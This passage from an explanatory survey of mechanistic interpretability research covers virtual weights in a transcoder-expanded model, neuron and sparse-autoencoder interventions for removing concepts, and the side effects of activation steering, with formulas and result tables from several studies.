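| Input to transcoder feature, directly | 21.0 million |
| Transcoder feature to output | 16.8 million |
| Input to output, through four attention heads | 83.9 million |
| Input to transcoder feature, through four attention heads | 83.9 million |
| Input to input, setting how much attention one pays to another | 104.9 million |

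The total is about 331 million, more than 100 times the number of parameters. With a correction for the transcoder's errors, the expanded model gives exactly the same predictions as the original.

In the word ACETYLCHOLINE, for example, the model correctly predicts "E" after "IN", although no single path through the model ranks "E" highest. The top token is "Mrs" for the direct path, "ely" for attention, and "ATION" for the transcoder's part of the network. The model predicts "E" because it is the only token that scores fairly highly on all three.

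The largest direct weight from "IN" goes to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. Tokens have known meanings, so a faulty dictionary can't explain this connection. The note attributes it to the narrow running total, because a weight trained separately would have had no reason to become large.

### Effectiveness and helpfulness

Turner and colleagues score each weight in two ways. Effectiveness estimates how much the model's predictions would change without the weight, whether for better or worse. For a weight w to a single output j, it is

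effectiveness = ½ w² E[s² pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)]

where s is the activity of the unit that the weight comes from, pⱼ is the probability the model gives to output j, and E is the average over the text. A large weight has almost no effect if its output is never plausible when its source is active. Suppose a source has an activity of 1 on 1% of tokens. A weight of 2 to an output with a probability of 0.01% has an effectiveness of 0.000002. A weight of 0.5 to an output with a probability of 50% is a quarter of the size but about 156 times as effective.

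Helpfulness is the average rise in the loss when the weight is removed. For the same kind of weight, it is

helpfulness = E[log(1 − pⱼ(1 − e^(−sw))) + sw], where the last term counts only when j is the correct next token

The last term of the formula is always 0 for the weight to "utions", because that token is never correct after "IN". The weight is positive, so the logarithm is negative whenever "IN" occurs, and removing the weight always lowers the loss. The weight does little damage because other parts of the model keep the probability of "utions" close to 0. Its effectiveness is about a thousandth that of the most effective weights from "IN". Ranked by effectiveness instead of size, the top weights from "IN" go to plausible capital letters, with "T" first and "E" second.

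The size of a weight is sometimes a good guide to whether it helps. A transcoder feature for Chinese text has its largest weights to pieces of Chinese characters, and these are helpful. But a feature for word endings in French and other European languages has its largest weights to Arabic script. Ranking the weights by effectiveness moved the Arabic ones down the list, but some harmful weights stayed at the top.

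Large weights can also cancel out. One feature is active on line breaks in computer code, yet its largest positive weights come from positions in the text. Positions also affect the feature through attention, and the two effects almost exactly offset each other. Line breaks activate the feature more easily than other blank characters, which have strongly negative weights to it and so need much more support from the surrounding code. Someone who read only the largest positive weights would wrongly conclude that the feature detects position.

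In a sample of 1,111 weights from all six groups, the large majority of the most effective weights were helpful. In each group, the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. Among moderately effective weights, helpful and harmful ones were mixed.

### How many connections are left

If most virtual weights are interference, removing the interference should leave a sparse network that people can read. Turner and colleagues removed weights, starting with the least effective, and measured the loss on new text in nats. A rise of 0.01 nats lowers the typical probability of the correct token by about 1%.

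| Share of virtual weights removed | Rise in loss |
|---|---|
| 45% | 0.0001 nats |
| 70% | 0.011 nats |
| 85% | 0.070 nats |

The full model has a loss of 3.38 nats, so removing 70% of the weights increases the loss very little. Almost 100 million weights still remain. Removing 99%, which leaves about as many weights as the original model has parameters, made the predictions much worse.

A weight's effectiveness does not show whether it is helpful or harmful, so a better criterion might allow a smaller network. Measuring the helpfulness of all 331 million weights would take too much computation, so Turner and colleagues measured 7,765 of them on a billion tokens. On average, 47.6% were helpful. At that rate, about 158 million weights in the whole model would be helpful.

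This figure exaggerates how much of the network matters. Most weights have a helpfulness close to 0, where small differences decide whether they count as helpful. The share was still in the tens of percent when the researchers counted only weights whose helpfulness was statistically distinguishable from 0, but with so much text even a negligible effect can be statistically significant. Helpful weights in the sample had a combined effect about 13 times as large as that of harmful ones, and 2.4% of all weights supplied 90% of the total help. That share is about 8 million weights, nearly three times the original number of parameters. Supplying 99% of the help would take 13.6% of the weights, or about 45 million. These totals assume that the effects of removing many weights add up, which is unlikely to be exactly true.

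### Whether a sparser description exists

Turner and colleagues think the number of helpful weights is large because of the choice of units. The same computation can have many connections in one set of units and few in another. Suppose that any of 1,000 tokens that end words can precede any of 1,000 tokens that begin them. This rule takes a million helpful connections if it is written as weights from token to token. With one feature for "ends a word" and another for "begins a word", it takes about 2,000 connections to the tokens and one between the features. Counting helpful weights between tokens would therefore greatly overstate how complicated the rule is.

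There may also be no set of units in which the whole model is sparse. Much of what a language model learns could be many small facts about which words tend to go together, with no short rule behind them. The note does not resolve this, but it proposes that better units could be recognised by checking whether nearly all the weights between them are ineffective or harmful. The small circuits that Arora and colleagues found among neurons do not settle the question either, because they describe particular tasks, and a model can use few connections for each task but still need a huge number for all of them together.

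The evidence so far comes from one tiny model. Its loss was still falling when training stopped, so longer training might have removed some of the harmful weights. Several transcoder features responded to more than one concept, and the attention heads probably did too. Better features might therefore change the counts considerably. Units in a model with more layers would also have many more ways to affect each other.

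Researchers also cannot remove only the connection from "IN" to "utions" by changing the model's original parameters, because each virtual weight is a product of matrices that thousands of other virtual weights share. They can delete the connection in the expanded version of the model, but that version quickly becomes impractical. With ten million features, a single table of connections between them would have 100 trillion entries. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), Anthropic's interpretability team has since moved away from its long-term aim of fully explaining networks by decomposing them into components, and now prioritizes work that could help AI safety within 6 to 18 months.

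## What suppressing or boosting shared neurons does to other concepts

In the four-neuron layer, each neuron helps represent three concepts, so switching one off affects all three. Silencing neuron 2 to remove cat lowers cat's reading from 1 to 0.5, below the threshold of 0.75. Car and snow also use neuron 2, so their readings fall from 1 to 0.5 too when they are present. Silencing neuron 1 instead would leave car and snow unchanged, but the readings for sport and boat would fall below the threshold.

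Partial suppression works better. Suppose neurons 1 and 2 each keep two thirds of their activity. Cat uses both, so its reading is at most 0.67 and stays below the threshold. Car, sport, boat and snow each use only one of the two neurons, so their readings fall only to 0.83, and music's stays at 1. All five remain above the threshold.

### Ideal removal and five ways to attempt it

Fereidouni and colleagues define ideal removal by the labels a model gives. If M(x) is the model's label for input x and M′(x) is its label after the intervention, removing concept c is ideal if

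M′(x) ≠ M(x) whenever M(x) = c

M′(x) = M(x) whenever M(x) ≠ c

The model must change its answer on every input it previously labeled c and keep its answer on all others. This test covers only the labels in the dataset, so a model could pass while losing an unrelated ability. The researchers therefore also measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting ordinary text. A perplexity of 7 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among seven equally likely tokens.

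They compared five methods. The bluntest, full masking, sets the 20% or 30% of neurons with the highest mean activity on the concept to 0. Two others come from *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (Haider, Rizwan and colleagues, 2025). Range suppression sets the same neurons to 0, but only when their activity is within 2.5 standard deviations of their mean for the concept. Adaptive dampening uses the same range but adjusts the suppression according to how far the activity is from that mean.

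AURA, from Suau, Delobelle and colleagues (2024), in *Whispering Experts*, gives each neuron one fixed multiplier:

multiplier = 2(1 − AUROC), for neurons with an AUROC above 0.5

AUROC is the probability that the neuron is more active on a random input with the concept than on a random input without it. Suppression silences a perfect detector and does not change a neuron that is no better than chance.

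The fifth method is the one Fereidouni and colleagues propose. It uses the posterior π(x), the probability that an activity of x came from the target concept, and applies

new activity = (1 − π(x)) · x

when x is within 2.5 standard deviations of the neuron's mean for the target. Outside this range there is too little data to estimate the posterior well, so the activity stays as it is.

The methods treat the neuron from the earlier example differently when the aim is to remove sport. Its activity is normally distributed around 1 for business and around 5 for sport, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases.

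| Activity before | Probability of sport | Full masking | Range suppression | AURA | Posterior method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03% | 0 | 1 | 0.005 | 1 |
| 3 | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.014 | 1.5 |
| 3.5 | 88% | 0 | 0 | 0.016 | 0.42 |
| 5 | 99.97% | 0 | 0 | 0.023 | 0.002 |

Full masking and AURA remove the shared neuron's signal for business as well as for sport. Range suppression leaves the neuron unchanged on most business texts but sets it to zero on the roughly 7% where its activity is above 2.5. The posterior method halves the neuron's activity when that activity is equally likely under both topics.

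All five methods push activity towards 0, and 0 is not always neutral. Lowering this neuron's activity from 1 to 0 would do little to remove the concept of business, because 0 is still much closer to business than to sport.

### Zeroing compared with gentler changes

Suau and colleagues wanted language models to write less toxic text, so they looked for neurons that detect toxic sentences. In MPT-7B, zeroing a small number of the best detectors reduced toxicity, but zeroing more than 2,000 raised both perplexity and toxicity. When they halved the neurons' activity instead, they could change about 4,000 neurons while largely preserving perplexity. Halving the activity of random neurons raised perplexity and barely affected toxicity.

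AURA, the gentler method, did not always work better than setting neurons to zero. In Falcon-7B, AURA cut toxicity by a factor of 2.1, compared with 1.1 for zeroing. In Mistral-7B, zeroing cut toxicity by a factor of 3.7 and raised perplexity by 0.54, while AURA cut toxicity by a factor of 2.2 and raised perplexity by 0.72. AURA's main advantage is that it doesn't require working out how many neurons to change in each model.

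Haider and colleagues measured the harm to other concepts in a GPT-2 model they had trained to sort encyclopedia entries into 14 kinds. Zeroing half of the neurons in a layer lowered accuracy on the target kind by 81 percentage points and on the others by 15. Range suppression of the same neurons lowered accuracy on the target kind by 78 points and on the others by only 1.5.

The results were much worse in Llama-3.2-3B, which had no special training for the task. Full masking lowered the target's score by 99 points and the other kinds' scores by 91, and raised perplexity from 7.0 to 12.2. Range suppression raised perplexity only to 7.9 but still lowered the other kinds' scores by 66 points, so a small rise in perplexity can accompany severe damage to particular concepts.

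### Neurons compared with sparse autoencoder features

Fereidouni and colleagues scored each intervention by its selectivity, which is the drop for the target concept minus the average drop for the other concepts. They calculated selectivity separately for accuracy and for confidence, the probability the model gives to its answer. For Gemma-2-2B, these two measures, four autoencoders and five datasets gave 40 comparisons between autoencoder features and neurons.

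| Method | Comparisons in which features scored higher than neurons |
|---|---|
| AURA | 40 of 40 |
| Posterior method | 38 of 40 |
| Adaptive dampening | 29 of 40 |
| Range suppression | 22 of 40 |
| Full masking | 19 of 40 |

AURA and the posterior method account for how a unit responds to the other concepts, while the remaining three methods use only its response to the target. Features separate concepts better than neurons do, but this seems to help reliably only when the intervention uses that separation. The 40 comparisons are not independent, since each neuron score is compared with four autoencoders and the results come from a single run.

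With full masking, features did better in 15 of 20 comparisons of accuracy but only 4 of 20 comparisons of confidence. For parts of speech, zeroing features in the large autoencoder with about 93 active features per token lowered accuracy by 67.6 points on both the target and the others, so its selectivity was 0. The masked set probably included nearly all the features active on any token, since there were so few.

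A high selectivity score can also hide harm to other concepts. An intervention that lowers the target by 60 points and the other concepts by 30 scores higher than one that lowers the target by 25 and leaves the others unchanged. The paper's appendix gives the two drops separately, and the table shows them for the posterior method, using the same large autoencoder.

| Concepts | Neurons: drop for target / others | Features: drop for target / others | Rise in perplexity: neurons / features |
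|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 27.6 / 5.1 | 58.1 / 27.8 | 0.57 / 0.34 |
| News topics | 35.6 / 0.8 | 62.4 / 2.2 | 0.39 / 0.23 |
| Emotions | 6.6 / 1.5 | 26.8 / 3.6 | 0.15 / 0.08 |
| DBpedia | 12.6 / 1.3 | 41.1 / 1.2 | 0.08 / 0.11 |
| Named entities | 9.2 / 1.2 | 54.1 / 3.3 | 0.20 / 0.16 |

For parts of speech, features were more selective than neurons (30 points against 22) but did more than five times as much harm to the other concepts. Features were a real improvement on the other four datasets, where they removed far more of the target concept than neurons did and the other concepts lost less than four points. None of these interventions was ideal, and using neurons to remove emotions and named entities hardly worked.

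A fairer comparison would use interventions that reduce accuracy on the target part of speech by similar amounts. Adaptive dampening of neurons lowered that accuracy by 56.7 points, close to the 58.1 for the intervention on features. But it lowered accuracy on the other parts of speech by 40.9 points, compared with 27.8 for features. So intervening on features affected the other parts of speech less here as well, though the two interventions used different methods.

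On Gemma, the posterior method raised perplexity less than the other four methods in all 25 settings. Full masking of neurons raised it most, by 11 to 24 points.

The results for a second model, an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, are less favourable to features. Applying the posterior method to features lowered accuracy on the target part of speech by 32.5 points and on the others by only 1.8, but it raised perplexity by 7.1, compared with 0.27 for neurons. Across the five datasets, perplexity rose 11 to 79 times as much for features as for neurons. An intervention can therefore be very selective among the labels in a dataset and still considerably damage the model's other predictions.

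### Neurons for personality traits

Those experiments only suppressed activity. Harada and Hamada (2026), in *Psychological Concept Neurons*, also boosted it, and they started with sets of neurons that overlapped little. The concepts were the "Big Five" personality traits: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, negative emotionality and open-mindedness. Llama-3-8B-Instruct classified each of the 60 statements in a standard questionnaire, 12 for each trait, by the trait it describes. The study therefore concerns how the model classifies statements about personality, not any personality of its own.

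To select neurons for a trait, Harada and Hamada ranked the 60 statements by each neuron's activity and calculated the neuron's average precision. For each of the trait's 12 statements, they took all the statements ranked at or above it and calculated the share that belong to the trait, then averaged the 12 shares. A neuron scores 1 if all 12 statements rank at the top. The highest-scoring neurons form the trait's set.

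The top 10% of neurons for any two traits overlapped far less than random sets of the same size would. This is partly because the selection method counts every statement about another trait as a negative example. A neuron that responds equally to extraversion and agreeableness mixes 24 statements about the two traits at the top of its list, so it scores only about 0.5 for each. Neurons that respond to only one trait rank above it, and it is left out of both sets. Harada and Hamada acknowledge that their method does not look for neurons that serve several traits.

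The top neurons for two traits would overlap less than chance even if no neuron had anything to do with personality. If a neuron ranked the statements at random, higher ranks for one trait's statements would leave lower ranks for those of the other four. With a score based on average rank, the scores for any two traits would have a correlation of −0.25, and the top 10% of neurons for each would overlap only about 40% as much as independent sets. Overlap below chance is therefore weak evidence that the model uses separate neurons for the traits.

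The interventions also used larger sets, the top 30% of neurons for each trait. Five such sets add up to 150% of the neurons, so some must overlap.

To boost a trait, the researchers fixed each of its neurons at the 99th percentile of that neuron's activity on statements about the trait. To suppress a trait, they fixed each of its neurons at the 1st percentile of that neuron's activity on statements about other traits. They counted a success when the answer changed to the target trait, and spillover when it changed to a third trait.

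The first test measured the effect on a linear probe for the traits at layer 16, using only statements that the probe had classified correctly. Boosting the target trait moved the probe's answer towards it with almost no spillover. Suppressing the original trait mostly caused spillover, with about four cases for every success. That is close to the ratio expected if the answer moved to one of the other four traits at random. Doing both worked best, with success rates above 80% for some traits and little spillover.

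The model's own answers were much harder to control. Harada and Hamada changed the top 30% of neurons across the whole model while it produced its one-word answer, and the success rate reached only about 50% at best. The results differed by trait:

| Target trait | Effect on the model's answer |
|---|---|
| Extraversion | Most reliable, with relatively little spillover |
| Agreeableness, negative emotionality | Some success, but about as much spillover, often to extraversion |
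| Conscientiousness, open-mindedness | Small effects |

Changing only the neurons in layer 16 almost never produced the target answer, even though the same kind of intervention there had strongly changed the probe's reading. The probe reads the layer directly, but the answer also depends on all the later layers, which can use other evidence about the statement. A change in a probe's reading is therefore poor evidence that an intervention controls what the model does.

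Harada and Hamada suggest that answers drifted to extraversion because its neurons overlapped more with those of the other traits. The model may instead tend to answer "extraversion" when something disturbs its activity. Boosting equally large random sets of neurons would help distinguish the two explanations. The study is also small, and it used the same 60 statements to choose the neurons and to test them.

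### Why separate neurons can still affect each other

Two concepts can interfere even if they have no neurons in common, because later layers combine their activity. Suppose neuron a serves one concept, neuron b serves another, and a neuron in the next layer computes ReLU(a + b − 1). When a and b are both 1, the output is 1. Silencing a lowers the output to 0, so b no longer affects the next layer, even though its own activity has not changed.

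Such interactions occur in language models. Ernst, Linhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models*, looked for small sets of neurons that make a model perform a task, such as translating an English word into French. Some of the 16 neurons that a linear estimate predicted would help most in Llama 3.2 (3B) made the correct answer less likely. When the researchers changed two neurons in different layers at once, the best strength differed between the two, and the combined effect was not the sum of their separate effects. They had to adjust the neurons jointly, over many steps, to find sets that worked well. In a test on several hundred concepts, similar sets of neurons steered related concepts, so overlap between sets still carries some information about their effects.

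Suppressing or boosting neurons can still affect one concept while barely affecting others. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification* compares how active each neuron is on text in seven languages and selects neurons whose activity for one language, or a small group, hardly overlaps with their activity for the rest.

*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) tested these neurons by replacing their activity with its average over the other languages, rather than with 0, which may not be neutral. In Llama-3.1-8B, this raised the prediction loss by 1.20 in the target language and by only 0.006 in the others. Moving random neurons by the same number of standard deviations raised the loss by 0.013 in both the target language and the others.

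The selection was much stricter than in the personality study, averaging about 425 neurons per language. Selectivity fell steadily as the researchers admitted neurons with less distinctive activity.

Chinese was the exception. Changing the neurons specific to Chinese raised the loss on Chinese text by only 0.01, because 93% of the neurons associated with Chinese also served other languages. Changing the 232 neurons that serve both Chinese and Japanese raised the loss by 1.24 for Chinese and 0.92 for Japanese. The researchers attribute this overlap to characters common to both writing systems. Suppressing only part of a neuron's range might still remove one language and spare the other, but only if the two languages produce different activity in these shared neurons. The selection doesn't guarantee this, because it requires only that both languages differ from the other five.

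## What steering one feature does to the rest of the model

Suppressing a concept usually means changing many neurons or features at once, but steering often changes a single dictionary feature in the hope of affecting only that feature's concept. Whether this works depends on how the feature's direction overlaps with everything else the model uses from the same layer, and on what later layers do with the change.

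### How the side effect arises

Steering feature j with strength δ adds δ times its direction to the layer's activity h:

h′ = h + δdⱼ

A linear reading of feature k is uₖ · h plus a constant. Steering therefore changes it by

uₖ · h′ − uₖ · h = δ(uₖ · dⱼ)

If the readout uses feature k's own direction, the change is δ(dₖ · dⱼ). For directions of length 1, this is δ times their cosine similarity, so steering with a strength of 2 raises the reading of a feature with a cosine similarity of 0.3 by 0.6. Doubling δ doubles the change. The change doesn't depend on the activity h, so in the steered layer the side effect is the same on every input.

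Neither is true once a later layer applies a nonlinear function. Suppose the directions for "wheel" and "coin" overlap by 0.3, and a neuron in the next layer computes 4 × ReLU(coin reading − 0.75). A real coin has a reading of 1, so this neuron's activity is 1. The table shows what happens when someone steers "wheel" on inputs without a coin.

| Coin reading before | Steering strength | Coin reading after | Activity of the later neuron |
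|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 0 | 3 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| 0 | 5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 0.3 | 2 | 0.9 | 0.6 |

At a strength of 2, the threshold removes the side effect. At 5, the neuron is three times as active as it would be for a real coin. The last row has the same strength as the first, but other cross-talk had already raised the coin reading to 0.3, so the side effect gets past the threshold. A test at one strength on one kind of input could easily miss the side effect.

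### Steering four known concepts

To find out whether steering affects other concepts, researchers need inputs on which they know all the relevant concepts. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, generated about 382,000 training sentences and 1,007 test sentences from a grammar that labels each sentence with four concepts:

| Concept | Values |
|---|---|
| Voice | Active, passive |
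| Tense | Present, past |
| Sentiment | Positive, neutral, negative |
| Domain | News, science, fantasy, other |

For example, "The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings" is active, present-tense, positive and about science. The researchers could also repeat some sentences to make two values, such as science and positive sentiment, occur together more often.

The researchers trained several types of sparse autoencoder on the activity of two language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. Most types used activity from the middle layer, but the sparse shift autoencoder used the differences in last-layer activity between pairs of sentences. The researchers also trained linear probes and tested publicly available autoencoders that had been trained on ordinary text.

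Before changing any features, they measured how well the features matched the concepts. Probes, which learn from the labels, did best until two concepts were almost perfectly correlated. Most autoencoder features responded to only one concept, and simple classifiers could recover every concept from the features. But each concept was spread over many features. A sparse probe generally needed about ten features before its performance levelled off, even for concepts as simple as tense.

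These results led Mueller and colleagues to expect that steering would be selective. They thought that if it failed, the reason would be that one feature was too small a part of its concept to change it. To test this, they took the feature that correlated best with each concept value and fixed it at five times its highest activity in the training data. They also added back the part of the layer's activity that the autoencoder could not reconstruct, so that reconstruction errors would not count as effects of steering. A linear probe on the model's last layer then scored every concept value.

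Let Sᵢⱼ be the change in the score for value j when steering the feature for value i. The two measures are

selectivity of i = |Sᵢᵢ| / Σ |Sᵢⱼ|

independence of i = |Sᵢᵢ| / Σ |Sⱼᵢ|

where both sums run over the values j of the other three concepts. Selectivity is high if the feature affects little besides its own concept, and independence is high if few other features affect that concept. A selectivity of 1 means that the feature changed its own value as much as all the values of the other concepts combined. With 11 values in total, a feature that changed everything equally would score between 0.11 and 0.14. The table gives the average scores for two levels of correlation between science and positive sentiment.

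| Autoencoder | Correlation | Pythia: independence | Pythia: selectivity | Gemma: independence | Gemma: selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.1 | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| ReLU | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| Top-K | 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| Top-K | 0.9 | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| Sparse shift | 0.1 | 0.42 | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| Sparse shift | 0.9 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.36 |

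Steering raised the intended concept, but every average score was below 1. In Gemma, steering a feature of the ReLU autoencoder changed the other concepts, in total, about four times as much as the intended one. Some individual features scored much higher, up to 1.29 for selectivity and 1.67 for independence. Correlated training data did not consistently lower the scores, so correlation between the concepts cannot be the main cause of the low scores.

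A feature that detects a concept may not be the best one for controlling it. Mueller and colleagues therefore repeated the test, using gradients to identify the features with the most influence on the probe. These features had much larger effects, but selectivity and independence were slightly lower.

Steering at five times the highest natural activity may push a model into states it never otherwise reaches, and weaker steering might be more selective. The test also used simple sentences and only four concepts. However, such a narrow test should be easy to pass, and a feature that also affects tense or sentiment here is unlikely to affect only its own concept among the thousands in ordinary text.

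### Additive does not mean isolated

Mueller and colleagues then steered two features at once. If the features do not interact, the joint effect on a concept should equal the sum of the separate effects:

change from steering i and j together = change from steering i + change from steering j

The researchers compared the joint effect of steering features together with the sum of their separate effects, at five strengths from 0.1 to 5 times each feature's highest activity. For the autoencoders in the table above, the sum explained between 98% and 100% of the variance in the joint effect. The researchers call features whose effects add up in this way disjoint.

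Steering effects can be additive even when selectivity is low, because additivity describes how the effects of two features combine, while selectivity describes how far each feature affects only its own concept. Suppose steering a science feature raises the science score by 4 and the positive-sentiment score by 2, while steering a positive-sentiment feature raises them by 1 and 5. If steering both raises the scores by 5 and 7, the effects are perfectly additive, even though each feature also raises the other concept's score.

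The basic side effect is always additive. Steering features i and j together changes a linear reading of feature k by δᵢ(uₖ · dᵢ) + δⱼ(uₖ · dⱼ), however large the overlaps are. A test for additivity therefore cannot detect this kind of cross-talk.

Isolated effects may also not add up when two features are steered together. Suppose the neuron from the earlier example, which computes ReLU(a + b − 1), is the only input to a third concept. Raising either a or b alone from 0 to 1 leaves that concept unchanged, but raising both activates it, so testing each feature separately would not reveal this effect.

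The additivity result is more informative for some autoencoders than for others. The model does almost no computation between a sparse shift autoencoder on the last layer and a linear probe on the same layer, so the effects of steering several features should add up almost automatically. For the other types, the change had to pass through half of the model's layers, so it is more surprising that the effects still added up. Effects do not always add up, as Ernst and colleagues found for neurons in different layers.

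Additivity is still useful. If it holds, someone who has measured the effects of 100 features separately can predict the effects of all 4,950 pairs. But they have to measure each feature's effect on every concept they care about.

### How well overlap predicts side effects

If side effects came only from overlapping directions, a researcher could predict them from a table of dot products. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, tested this with 67 behaviours, such as being concise or admitting uncertainty, in three language models with 4 to 12 billion parameters. They computed a direction for each behaviour by subtracting the model's average activity on prompts that discourage it from the average on prompts that encourage it. Steering with these directions works the same way as steering with directions from a sparse autoencoder. Another language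 model rated each steered answer on all 67 behaviours, from 1 to 4.

Between 33% and 50% of the pairs had a statistically significant side effect, or about 22 to 33 for each steered behaviour. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points, compared with 0.007 for random directions. A single pattern explained about 64% of the variance. Steering tended to make answers either more elaborate or terser, which changed many ratings at once.

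The similarity between the steering directions explained at most 23% of the variance in side effects. One reason is that cosine similarity is symmetric, while side effects often are not. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model admit uncertainty more often, but steering towards admitting uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with significant effects both ways, the two effects had opposite signs in 18% to 26% of cases. Separate readout weights can produce this asymmetry even in a linear model.

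Ong and colleagues made better predictions by using separate readouts and estimating how a change travels to a later layer. They fitted a linear map W from one layer to the other on ordinary text, and trained a probe rₖ to detect each behaviour k in the later layer. The predicted side effect is then proportional to

rₖ · (Wdⱼ)

For the largest predicted effects, this method gave the correct sign in 68% to 78% of cases, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common sign. The predicted and measured rankings of side effects correlated at only 0.27 to 0.39, so the method can suggest what to test, but testing is still necessary.

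How well geometry predicts side effects also varies between models. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, steered 300 autoencoder features in each of four models and counted how many features in a later layer changed noticeably. Predictions based only on the dictionary's geometry correlated with this count at 0.54 in Llama-3.1-8B, 0.51 in GPT-2 small, 0.33 in Gemma-2-2B and 0.09 in Pythia-70M. In GPT-2, steering features in crowded parts of the dictionary changed more of the later features.

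Crowding may also help steering succeed. Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Steer*, measured how strongly they had to steer a feature to raise a model's rate of refusing requests by ten percentage points. Features with many close neighbours tended to need less strength, with a correlation of −0.55 in the clearest case and much weaker correlations in other models. The researchers suggest that steering such a feature also raises neighbours that promote refusal. If so, steering succeeds partly through cross-talk, but they did not measure effects on other behaviours, so this explanation remains untested.

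A broader measure adds up the changes along many directions. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, define collateral damage as

E[(f · (h′ − h))²]

where the average is over the directions f of all features other than the target. In Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, this measure had a correlation below −0.9 with accuracy on each of six benchmarks. That is a strong relationship, but stronger steering would increase the measure and could reduce accuracy for other reasons too.

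### A bound on the error of an intervention

Reducing overlap should remove some side effects, though overlap does not explain all of them. Miller and colleagues proved the upper limit on side effects described earlier, and their causal model shows what the limit covers. In the causal model, a list of feature strengths z determines the true output through the scores Az, one for each possible output. The same list also produces the layer's activity Dz. The network reads the strengths back from this activity as DᵀDz and computes the scores ADᵀDz. If all the directions were perpendicular, DᵀD would be the identity matrix I and the two sets of scores would be equal.

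Raising the strength of feature j by δ changes z to z + δeⱼ, where eⱼ is 1 for feature j and 0 for all others. The two sets of scores then differ by

A(DᵀD − I)(z + δeⱼ)

Softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and two sets of probabilities differ by at most half as much as the scores that produced them. Squaring this gives a factor of ¼. Separating the parts with z and δeⱼ at most doubles that factor, to the ½ in the theorem, because ‖a + b‖² ≤ 2‖a‖² + 2‖b‖².

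If K of the n features are active at random, and their strengths are independent with mean 0 and variance σ², the limit becomes

average squared difference ≤ ½‖A‖² (n − 1)μ(D)(Kσ² + δ²)

where μ(D) is the mean squared overlap. With 20 active features and a variance of 1, the baseline term Kσ², which comes from cross-talk already present, is 20. Steering with a strength of 1 raises the limit by only 5%, but a strength of 10 makes it six times as high.

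The assumptions are strict. The strengths must determine the scores linearly, the model must read each feature along its own direction, and the features must account for all of the layer's activity. Changing one feature must not change the others. The simpler form also requires the strengths to average 0, but an autoencoder's active features normally have positive strengths.

Even then, more than one concept may change when the difference is small. In the ideal model used for the theorem's comparison, the matrix A may let one feature affect many outputs. Those effects are not side effects under the theorem, though someone who wants an isolated change would consider them so.

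### The least overlap among 65,536 features

Miller and colleagues applied the theory to an autoencoder with 65,536 features for a layer of Gemma 2 2B, which has 2,304 dimensions. By the Welch bound, the mean squared overlap must be at least

(65,536 − 2,304) / (2,304 × 65,535) ≈ 0.00042

The root-mean-square overlap is therefore at least about 0.0205. Random directions in 2,304 dimensions are close to this minimum, at 0.0208, so no training method can make a dictionary of this size much closer to perpendicular, on average, than random directions are. Training can only remove the additional overlap that ordinary autoencoders learn.

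If two features have an overlap of 0.02, steering one with strength δ changes the other's reading by about 2% of δ, which a threshold could easily remove. But there are 65,535 other features, and for an average feature the squares of these changes add up to at least 27δ², so their combined size is more than five times that of the intended change. They matter little if later layers filter them out or if they cancel, but they matter a great deal if an output depends on many of them in the same direction.

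The theorem guarantees little in this case. Even with the least possible overlap, 20 active features, a variance of 1 and a steering strength of 1, its upper limit is about 288‖A‖². The squared difference between two lists of probabilities can never exceed 2, so the limit is informative only if ‖A‖ is below about 0.08. The theorem is a reason to try reducing overlap, but whether that helps has to be tested experimentally.

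### Swapping names, animals and locations

For their experiment, Miller and colleagues continued training an existing Top-K autoencoder with a penalty on overlap:

loss = relative reconstruction error + λ Σ (dᵢ · dⱼ)², where the sum runs over pairs of different features

Calculating this for every pair would have been too slow, so each training step used 1,024 random features. The researchers placed the autoencoder after layer 13 of the model's 26 layers, so later layers received only its reconstruction. They then froze the feature directions and trained the rest of the system to work with them, using mathematical word problems. They compared three penalties with no penalty (λ = 0).

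The main test swapped male first names. In 30 problems, the researchers switched off the feature for the name in the question and switched on the feature for another name. With 12 names, this gave 3,960 cases. Ideally, the model would use the new name and otherwise solve the problem as before. In one example outside this set, they replaced the feature for "Mike" with one for aquariums, and the model wrote about "Aquaman" but still gave the correct answer, 624.

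With the strictest penalty, the model used the new name in 74.9% of cases, compared with 62.2% without a penalty. Its accuracy on the problems did not change significantly. The researchers also tested five animals and five locations, and measured how much of the original solution remained after each swap. The first measure in the table is the share of the original tokens that appear in the same order in the new solution, so higher is better. The second is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the features active in the two solutions, so lower is better.

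| Concepts | Measure | λ = 0 | λ = 10⁻⁶ | λ = 10⁻⁵ | λ = 10⁻⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names | Text kept | 0.763 | 0.746 | 0.730 | 0.773 |
| Names | Change in active features | 0.222 | 0.254 | 0.235 | 0.214 |
| Animals | Text kept | 0.761 | 0.793 | 0.797 | 0.819 |
| Animals | Change in active features | 0.259 | 0.243 | 0.229 | 0.246 |
| Locations | Text kept | 0.898 | 0.894 | 0.871 | 0.894 |
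| Locations | Change in active features | 0.236 | 0.246 | 0.251 | 0.182 |

Compared with no penalty, the strictest penalty clearly raised the text-kept score for animals, from 0.761 to 0.819, but barely raised it for names. For locations, the score fell from 0.898 to 0.894. The paper's discussion reports the clear improvement for locations, but the improvement in its data is for animals. The active features also changed less with the strictest penalty for names and locations, while the difference for animals was within the margin of error. For names, the two weaker penalties did worse than no penalty on both measures, although they had reduced the overlap.

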